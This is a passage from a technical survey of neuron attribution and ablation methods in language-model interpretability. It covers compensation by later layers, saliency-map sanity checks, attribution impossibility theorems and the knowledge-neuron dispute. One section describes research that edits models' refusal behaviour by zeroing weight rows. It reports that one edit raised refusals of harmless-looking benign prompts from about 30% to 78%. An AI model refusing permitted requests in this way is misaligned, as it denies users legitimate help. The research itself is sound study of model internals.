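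Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation involves no reserve that switches on after damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model, the "core", that carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then varied the core's signal in steps and measured the contribution E of neurons and other directions in later layers:

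E(λ) = own + γ × λ

Here λ is 1 for the core's normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. A negative γ means the direction works against the core. Of the 81 directions tested, 52 worked against the core and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to the measurements at three values of λ predicted those at two values in between reasonably well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that starts only after a large loss would not produce a straight line.

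This is a narrow test, with one task and directions chosen because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth. If the result holds more widely, it matters for gradient scores. A neuron's gradient already includes the reactions of later layers, so it should capture a response proportional to the change in activation. If later layers largely offset a neuron's effect in this way, both its gradient score and its ablation effect will be small. A backup that switches on abruptly is harder to detect, because the gradient at the normal activation doesn't reflect it.

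### Different rows that install the same refusal

Eswar and colleagues provide evidence of redundancy on a larger scale. Besides the perplexity tests, their audit tried to make four instruction-tuned models refuse more harmful requests by zeroing rows of their weight matrices. The requests came from five areas: hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law. The score contrasts harmful and harmless prompts:

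1. For each prompt, compute a margin between the logits of words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", and words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure".
2. Estimate each row's contribution to the margin with integrated gradients or relevance propagation, and keep only contributions that favour compliance.
3. Average these over harmful prompts and, separately, over matched harmless prompts. Convert both averages to percentile ranks within each layer.
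4. Combine the ranks, with a penalty for rows that matter for language in general.

The final score is

S = (rank on harmful − rank on harmless) − λ × (rank for general language)

where λ is now the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, a row with ranks of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.4. A row that matters everywhere, with ranks of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99, scores about −0.48.

Llama 3.1 8B originally refused 48.8% of the hateful requests. It refused 82.4% after Eswar and colleagues zeroed the rows selected by relevance propagation, and 84.4% after they zeroed those selected by integrated gradients. Selecting rows by mean activation lowered refusals to 12.4%, but that comparison is unequal because activation size does not show whether a row promotes refusal or compliance. Eswar and colleagues tried at least 36 settings for each combination of model, method and area and reported the best one that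 met their limits, which probably makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

The two gradient-based methods selected largely different rows. About 6 to 11% of the rows in each method's top 1% were also in the other's, which corresponds to a Jaccard index (shared rows divided by all rows on either list) of 3 to 6%. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets can install refusal.

The sets may differ less than these figures suggest, because two methods could switch off the same neuron through different rows. Zeroing either the gate row or the w_in row silences an MLP neuron, and on Llama 3.1 8B these two kinds of row made up 77.6% of the top 1% under relevance propagation. This is unlikely to explain all of the difference, since relevance propagation favoured late layers in this model and integrated gradients favoured early ones. Counting shared neurons as well as shared rows would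 show how much of the difference it explains.

To check whether choosing the right layers was enough, they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. They did this only for relevance propagation on Llama 3.1 8B, with three random selections per area.

| Area | Refusals, selected rows | Refusals, random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
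| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medicine | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Law | 56.0% | 0.5% |

Which rows are removed clearly matters, but the selected rows had passed a filter that protects general language ability, and the random rows had not. The medical and legal edits removed 10% of all rows, and removing that many at random may have left the model too damaged to write a recognisable refusal. A stricter control would also match the random rows to the selected ones on their importance for general language.

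Neither method was best on every model. These are the average refusal rates over the five areas:

| Model | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | Areas where integrated gradients did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53% | 72% | 4 of 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 81% | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 67% | 3 of 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 79% | 2 of 5 |

Eswar and colleagues describe this as a reversal between architectures, but the averages look more like a clear advantage in the two small Llama models that disappears in both larger models. Either way, a method that worked on one model needs retesting on other models.

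### Sufficient, necessary and unique

A successful ablation can support several different claims. Take the six "an" neurons:

| Claim | How to test it | Result for the "an" group |
|---|---|---|
| The set is sufficient | Keep only the set and see whether the behaviour survives | Yes, within its six layers |
| The set is necessary | Remove the set and see whether the behaviour fails | Yes, on most prompts |
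| Every member is necessary | Remove each member separately | No |
| The set is unique | Look for another set that also passes | No, because two of its members do nearly as well |

Whether a set of neurons is sufficient depends on what else the researcher leaves intact. In this test, the attention heads and the MLPs of 26 other layers still worked, so the six neurons do not implement the grammar of "an" by themselves.

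In the refusal experiments, Eswar and colleagues call a set of rows sufficient if zeroing it is enough to produce refusal, whereas Shilov and colleagues call a set of neurons sufficient if keeping it is enough to preserve a prediction. A set can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Eswar and colleagues say they do not claim that their rows are necessary or unique. Sufficiency in their sense is enough for editing a model, but not for claiming that the rows are the mechanism of refusal.

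### A procedure for testing a set

A reasonable test of a selected set has these steps:

1. Fix the set, the metric and the criteria for success before looking at the test prompts. Gupta and colleagues chose their heads on 1,000 prompts and kept 2,000 others for evaluation.
2. Sample the test prompts by the behaviour, including prompts on which the set might fail.
3. Run the three tests that Shilov and colleagues use: remove the set, remove the other neurons in the same layers, and remove both.
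4. Remove members individually and in combinations. Six neurons have only 64 subsets, but 20 have more than a million, so larger sets require sampling.
5. Repeat the tests on control sets and with a second kind of ablation.
6. Measure what else changes.
7. With the set removed, score the remaining neurons again to look for backups.

The last step is important for claiming that the list is complete. Ahmad and colleagues mention concurrent work by Gong and colleagues that finds backup components this way, by measuring how much more ablating a component matters once the primary set is removed.

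Random neurons are the easiest control to beat. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking up to 1,000 random MLP neurons left perplexity largely stable. A layer-matched control is harder to beat because it takes as many random neurons from each layer as the selected set does. In the audit's perplexity test on Llama 3.1 8B, relevance propagation easily beat random rows from the whole model. But random rows from the same layers gave a lower perplexity than relevance propagation (459 versus 830), so its advantage came from the choice of layers, not the choice of rows within them. For integrated gradients, the choice of rows mattered, with a perplexity of 98 compared with 1,301 for its layer-matched control.

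A shuffled control, like the one Shilov and colleagues used, preserves each group's size and how often each neuron appears, so it tests whether the particular combination matters or whether any important neurons from those layers would work as well.

Smaller sets are easier to test fairly, because a large set can make a proper control impossible. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a group of 443 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 attention heads. The group includes more than half the heads in 17 layers, so any layer-matched control must share some of its heads. The closest control shared 222 heads with the group and destroyed 90.5% of the ability under study, compared with 97.1% for the group itself. A control of equal size drawn from the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9%, but it could not match the group's layers.

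Checking for side effects takes several measurements because perplexity can miss them. When Eswar and colleagues used relevance propagation to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse hateful requests, perplexity rose by only a few points and the model refused just 0.4% of the matched harmless prompts. But its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 51% to 29%, and its refusals on a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful rose from about 30% to 78%. In the medical and legal edits, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to zero.

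### Ablation as the ground truth

Most evaluations of gradient scores treat ablation results as the ground truth. The standard objection is that ablation puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, so a change in output may come from the unusual state rather than from the loss of what the neurons contributed.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama separated these two causes in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024). Replacing a neuron's activation with any constant removes the same information, so differences between constants must come from how unusual the resulting state is. They replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which normally predicts 60.1% of next tokens correctly. Accuracy fell to 51.3% with each neuron's most common value, 49.7% with its average and 48.0% with zero. Values from random or generated text lowered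 it to between 18 and 27%. The gap between zero and mean ablation was small here, but most of these attention neurons are centred near zero. It could be much larger for an MLP neuron that is usually close to 8.

Another problem, raised by Ahmad and colleagues, is that standard ablations change a neuron's signal by an uncontrolled amount. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Zeroing it on the true statement pushes it beyond its value for "false". Zeroing it on the false statement moves it further from its value for "true", which exaggerates the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. Setting the neuron to the average, 2, would remove the signal in both cases. But if another pair of statements gives activations of 2.2 and 2.0, setting the neuron to 2 reverses the signal on the true statement and changes nothing on the false one. Setting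 the neuron to each pair's midpoint avoids this but requires matched prompts.

Eswar and colleagues reply to the first objection with four arguments. They compare removing the highest-ranked rows with removing the same number of lowest-ranked rows, so they expect any general disruption from ablation to cancel out. Removing random rows does not reliably produce the same gap. Layer-matched random rows do not install refusal. Finally, the edited models keep their fluency and much of their ability, which a broken model would not.

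The first argument is weak, because the shock depends on which rows one removes. Zeroing a row whose output is always large can cause a big disturbance even if the row carries no information about the prompt, while zeroing a row that is nearly always inactive causes none. Random removals also give an unstable baseline. On Gemma-3-12B, the average perplexity after removing a random 30% of rows was 148 million in one set of runs and 3.2 billion in another. The fourth argument is much better, at least for the hate and crime edits, where the models still wrote fluently. It doesn't apply to the medical and legal edits, which destroyed mathematical ability.

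Retraining the model after each removal would make the altered state normal, but it would also let the remaining neurons learn the lost function. Retraining therefore tests whether the model can do without the neurons, not whether the original model used them. To test whether it used them, it is more useful to repeat the experiment without retraining, setting the neurons to zero, to their average values, and to their values on matched prompts. An effect that appears only at zero is more likely to come from the intervention, while an effect that appears with all three is better evidence that the model relies on the set.

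## What the criticism of saliency maps means for neuron scores

Between 2017 and 2022, several research groups reported serious problems with saliency maps for image classifiers. Neuron scores use the same formulas, with activations in place of pixel values, so they share some of these problems. A separate problem arises when researchers conclude from a high score that a neuron represents a concept or stores a fact.

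### Maps that survive random weights

The best-known criticism of saliency maps comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, from the output layer downwards, and compared the maps before and after. A map that shows what a model has learned should look completely different once the weights are random. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but not use to predict anything new.

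Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass, gave almost the same maps when all the weights were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that highlights sharp transitions in an image without a trained model.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the saliency maps for a photo of a bird still showed a recognisable bird. The absolute scores still ranked the pixels in a similar order, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. This happens because both methods multiply by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image.

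Neuron scores involve the same multiplication, here of activation by gradient. If the logarithms of the absolute activation and the absolute gradient vary independently across neurons with equal standard deviations, replacing the gradients with unrelated ones of the same spread still leaves a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the old and new absolute scores. If the standard deviation is twice as large for the log activations as for the log gradients, the correlation is 0.8. A ranking by absolute score can therefore look fairly stable even when the gradient, the only factor that involves the output, is meaningless. The gradient matters at least in Llama 3.1 8B, where Shilov and colleagues explained far fewer prompts without it.

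A similar test on neurons can randomise only the layers above the ones being scored, so that the activations stay the same and only the gradients change. If the top-ranked neurons hardly change, their ranking mostly reflects activation. Randomising the lower layers as well would make the test less useful, because the activations would also change, and a randomised neuron has nothing in common with the trained neuron in the same position.

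A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argues that the results of the original sanity checks depend on the images and the task. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. If a picture contains only one object, a trained and a random model may highlight the same pixels because there is nothing else to highlight. An equivalent test for neurons would be to score them on one prompt for two unrelated outputs. If the two lists of neurons are nearly identical, the scores probably reflect general activity.

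*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, on images, every tested method that leaves the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to randomised weights. Methods that modify it, such as RelP, may therefore need the weight-randomisation test more. But the failure of guided backpropagation is not direct evidence against RelP, because RelP does not discard negative gradients.

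Eswar and colleagues ran a randomisation test on internal units in 2026, but they shuffled a ranking instead of the model's weights. In their pruning audit of Llama 3.1 8B, the relevance-propagation ranking alone gave a perplexity of 830, and averaging it with the integrated-gradients ranking lowered this to 66. When they shuffled the integrated-gradients ranks before averaging, the perplexity was 119. They conclude that averaging two lists does not by itself explain the result. However, about three quarters of the improvement over relevance propagation, on a logarithmic scale, remained after the shuffling, so most of it did not depend on which individual rows integrated gradients ranked low.

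### Shifting the zero point

A second criticism is that some changes alter the explanation without altering the model's predictions. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks for recognising handwritten digits. One took pixel values between 0 and 1, and the other took the same images with values shifted to between −1 and 0. To compensate for the shift, they changed the bias of each first-layer neuron from b to b − w · c, where w is the neuron's weight vector and c is the shift. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every image.

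The two networks also had identical gradients, but gradient times input gave them different maps, as did integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gave matching maps, because the shift moved black from 0 to −1 along with every other pixel value. The maps differed again when Kindermans and colleagues shifted different pixels by different amounts, in a chequered pattern.

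The same thing can happen to a neuron in a layer with biases. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, an average of 0.5 and a gradient of 2, and m is linear. Its score is 4 against zero and 3 against its average. If we add 10 to its activation on every input and adjust the next layer's bias to cancel the effect, the model's outputs don't change, but the score against zero rises to 24. The score against the average stays at 3, because any constant shift moves the activation and its average by the same amount.

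Checking the score by zero ablation would not reveal the problem. Setting the shifted neuron to zero lowers m by 24, because zero is now far outside the neuron's usual range. The score matches this drop, but the sizes of the score and the drop both depend on an arbitrary zero point.

Zero is a less arbitrary baseline for the neurons of a Llama-type model, because a neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the residual stream and the down-projection has no bias that could absorb a shift. The criticism applies more to SAE latents when researchers replace a latent's value with the projection of the whole activation vector onto its decoder direction, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing do. A projection of zero has no special meaning, so they sensibly use the average as the baseline.

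### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found that saliency maps can change drastically when an image barely changes. When they altered every pixel of 512 correctly classified images by a small random amount, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether they used the plain gradient, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. Perturbations designed to change the map altered it much more than random ones did, and could even move the highlighted region from a truck to a cloud. The predicted label stayed the same in all cases.

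The effect arises because changing the input by a vector δ changes the gradient, to first order, by Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero, so the map never changes. In a strongly curved model with many inputs, tiny changes to each input can add up to a large change in the gradient.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the two gradients to the fragility of the network, not to the saliency methods. Each gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at its own image. This defense of gradients is weaker for neuron scores, because they are supposed to predict the effect of a large change in activation. If the gradient varies a lot between nearly identical inputs, it may also vary as the neuron's activation moves to its baseline value, so an unstable score is a reason to check the neuron by patching.

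A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so for a language model the closest equivalent to a tiny change in an image is a paraphrase. Averaging scores over many prompts reduces the noise. Suppose a neuron's signed score averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. A single prompt gives almost no information about the average, but over 400 independent prompts the standard error falls to 0.05, a quarter of the average. Four hundred paraphrases of one sentence would give less information, because their scores are correlated. An average also hides real differences between prompts. For example, the "an" neurons that Shilov and colleagues found hardly matter when the rest of the phrase already determines the next word.

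### The impossibility theorems

The most general criticism is mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who wants to know how a model's output responds as one feature moves within a distance δ of its actual value. For example, does the output rise or fall? The person sees only the attribution scores and has to choose between two possible behaviours. The theorem assumes the following:

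- **Completeness:** the scores of all features add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- **Baseline:** the feature can take any value in an interval that contains the range within δ, and the baseline has some probability of falling inside this interval but outside the range.
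- **Rich models:** the possible models include every one that shows the behaviour in question within the range and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, any decision based only on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no complete and linear method can guarantee better results than guessing. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages over different orders of adding features.

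A model with one neuron shows why. Suppose the neuron's activation h is 0 at the baseline and 1 on the actual input. In the first version of the model, m = h. In the second, m = 3h up to h = 0.5 and m = 2 − h after that. In both versions, m goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activation, so completeness requires the neuron's score to be 1. But raising the activation slightly above 1 raises m in the first version and lowers it in the second, so someone who used the score to guide steering would be wrong in the second case.

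The score of 1 correctly predicts the effect of setting the neuron to zero. The theorem is about behaviour near the actual activation and requires part of the baseline to lie outside the range in question, so a complete score may still predict the effect of ablation to a single fixed baseline. Such scores can fail when many neurons change together, as in the earlier example with the smaller of two activations.

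The theorem also does not cover activation times gradient, because this product is not complete. In the second version of the model, the product is 1 × (−1) = −1. Its sign is correct for raising the activation, which lowers m, but wrong for ablation. The fact that the theorem does not cover the product is therefore no reason to trust it.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove two positive results themselves. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one. For larger changes, one can evaluate the model repeatedly. If its output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, n random evaluations detect a change larger than ε with a probability of at least

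1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations are enough for 92%. For ten features that can interact, getting above 90% takes about 20,000 evaluations by the paper's calculation. Direct testing is therefore practical for one neuron, but testing every combination of values for even a small group quickly requires too many evaluations.

The theorem describes the worst case, so scores could still work well on networks that people train in practice. The study tested this with ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient was sometimes much better on tabular data but not on images. The tests only covered changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, so they provide little evidence about whether integrated gradients predict the effect of a full ablation.

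*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Two such methods may therefore agree because they share axioms, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a newer theorem that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The theorem requires only the Rashomon property, which usually means that equally good models can rely on different features. This matters for a bank that retrains its credit model every year and expects the explanations to stay the same. It is less of a problem for neurons, because nobody expects neuron 270 to have the same function after retraining from scratch. But it is a reason not to generalise from a list of neurons in one trained model to how language models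 in general perform a task.

### What averaging and intervention can answer

Researchers can respond to these criticisms by averaging neuron scores over many prompts and by changing the selected neurons to check them, though the two methods answer different criticisms. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did both with SAE latents. They compared the steering effects with the typical range for random latents, so a small change in the graded behaviour did not automatically count as a success.

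| Criticism | Does averaging over prompts help? | Does changing the neuron directly help? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores may mostly reflect activation | No, because neurons that are always active stay near the top | Yes, if the output does not depend on them |
| Scores depend on the zero point | No | Only if the intervention uses a better baseline, such as the average |
| Scores change between similar inputs | Yes, if one averages signed scores | Yes, for each input tested |
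| Complete scores do not determine local behaviour | No | Yes, at the activations tested |

Intervention is clearly the more powerful of the two. If changing a neuron has a large measured effect, that result holds whether or not the score that selected the neuron was reliable. But intervention still misses neurons that ranked too low for anyone to test, and it shows only what the output depends on, which is not enough to establish what a neuron represents.

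### Does an important neuron represent a concept?

Neurons can raise the probability of a correct answer in different ways. One neuron may help retrieve a fact, and another may pass on a fact that an earlier layer retrieved. A third may promote a letter that happens to label the right option, like the neuron for "B" that Chen and colleagues removed from their lists. All three can have high scores and large ablation effects.

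The "provocative" latent that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found shows how much a description depends on the evidence used to write it. GPT-5 described the texts that activate the latent most strongly as long political argumentation, including civic policy and ideological conflict. The words its decoder direction promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "evil". The latent normally responds to political commentary, but steering with it makes the model's text aggressive, so a description based only on activations or only on steering would have been incomplete.

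To support the claim that a neuron represents a concept, researchers should show that it responds to the concept in different wordings and contexts, and not to things that merely occur near it. Changing the neuron should also affect other outputs that depend on the concept, not just the word used to find the neuron. Arora and colleagues' experiment with the "Texas" neurons comes closer to this than most experiments, because suppressing those neurons made the model name the capital of another state.

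### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The claim that neurons store knowledge is stronger still. It assumes that the MLP works as a kind of memory, in which a neuron's input weights detect a pattern and its output weights promote a response. For example, a neuron might detect text about the capital of Ireland and promote "Dublin". The association would then be stored in the weights, and the activation would only show that the model is using it.

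Dai and colleagues supported this view by showing that suppressing a few selected neurons in BERT makes the correct answer less likely. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same selection method to grammar. They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun, and found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. The method selected the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% of pairings with "that".

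Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "both", "several" and other plural words that had not been used to select it. But it also affected "scattered", which usually goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. By their measures, facts and grammar were localised to a similar degree and in the same upper layers.

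Suppressing the neurons had little effect on the model's choices. On four sets of sentences, it reduced how often BERT preferred the correct form by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. For facts, Yao and colleagues found that editing knowledge neurons succeeded in only 1.7 to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits the output weights of one MLP layer. ROME reliably changes the answer to the edited prompt, but the change often doesn't extend to closely related prompts. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. They argue that MLPs store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

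The small number of changed choices is weak evidence against storage, since redundancy is common and other neurons may hold the same information. The failed edits show that ROME does not replace everything the model has learned about a fact, but the model may store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately. The effect on "scattered" is stronger evidence because it directly shows that the plural neuron affects words outside the grammatical category.

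The dispute is partly about what "knowledge" means. The experiments are compatible with neurons storing some knowledge if the word means any association in the weights that helps produce a correct answer, but a few neurons do not seem to be enough if the model must also apply the fact consistently to synonyms and reversed statements. Under either definition, finding a compact set of neurons is not evidence that the set contains a fact, because the selection method found equally compact sets for grammar.

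### Does finding a neuron tell you where to edit?

It seems natural to edit a model where it stores the information one wants to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing:

1. Add noise to the subject of the prompt, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
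2. Restore the original MLP outputs at one token position in five neighbouring layers.
3. Measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

They then used ROME to insert a false answer at different layers, and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had found the fact. In most layers, the two were almost unrelated. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

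One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

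They suggest that many layers could hold a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. On this view, tracing can correctly identify where the model normally carries the information and still be a poor guide to where to edit. Likewise, a successful edit does not prove that the edited layer originally held the information. Niu and colleagues accept the tracing results but reject the conclusion that a better understanding of mechanisms may not help with control. They think the problem is that current methods treat MLPs in isolation instead of considering the whole circuit.

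Hase and colleagues' experiment tested layers rather than single neurons, and it did not use gradient scores. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's steering results are more encouraging, but they compare two lists of latents. A test closer to Hase and colleagues' would check whether intervening on a latent or neuron works better when its score is higher.
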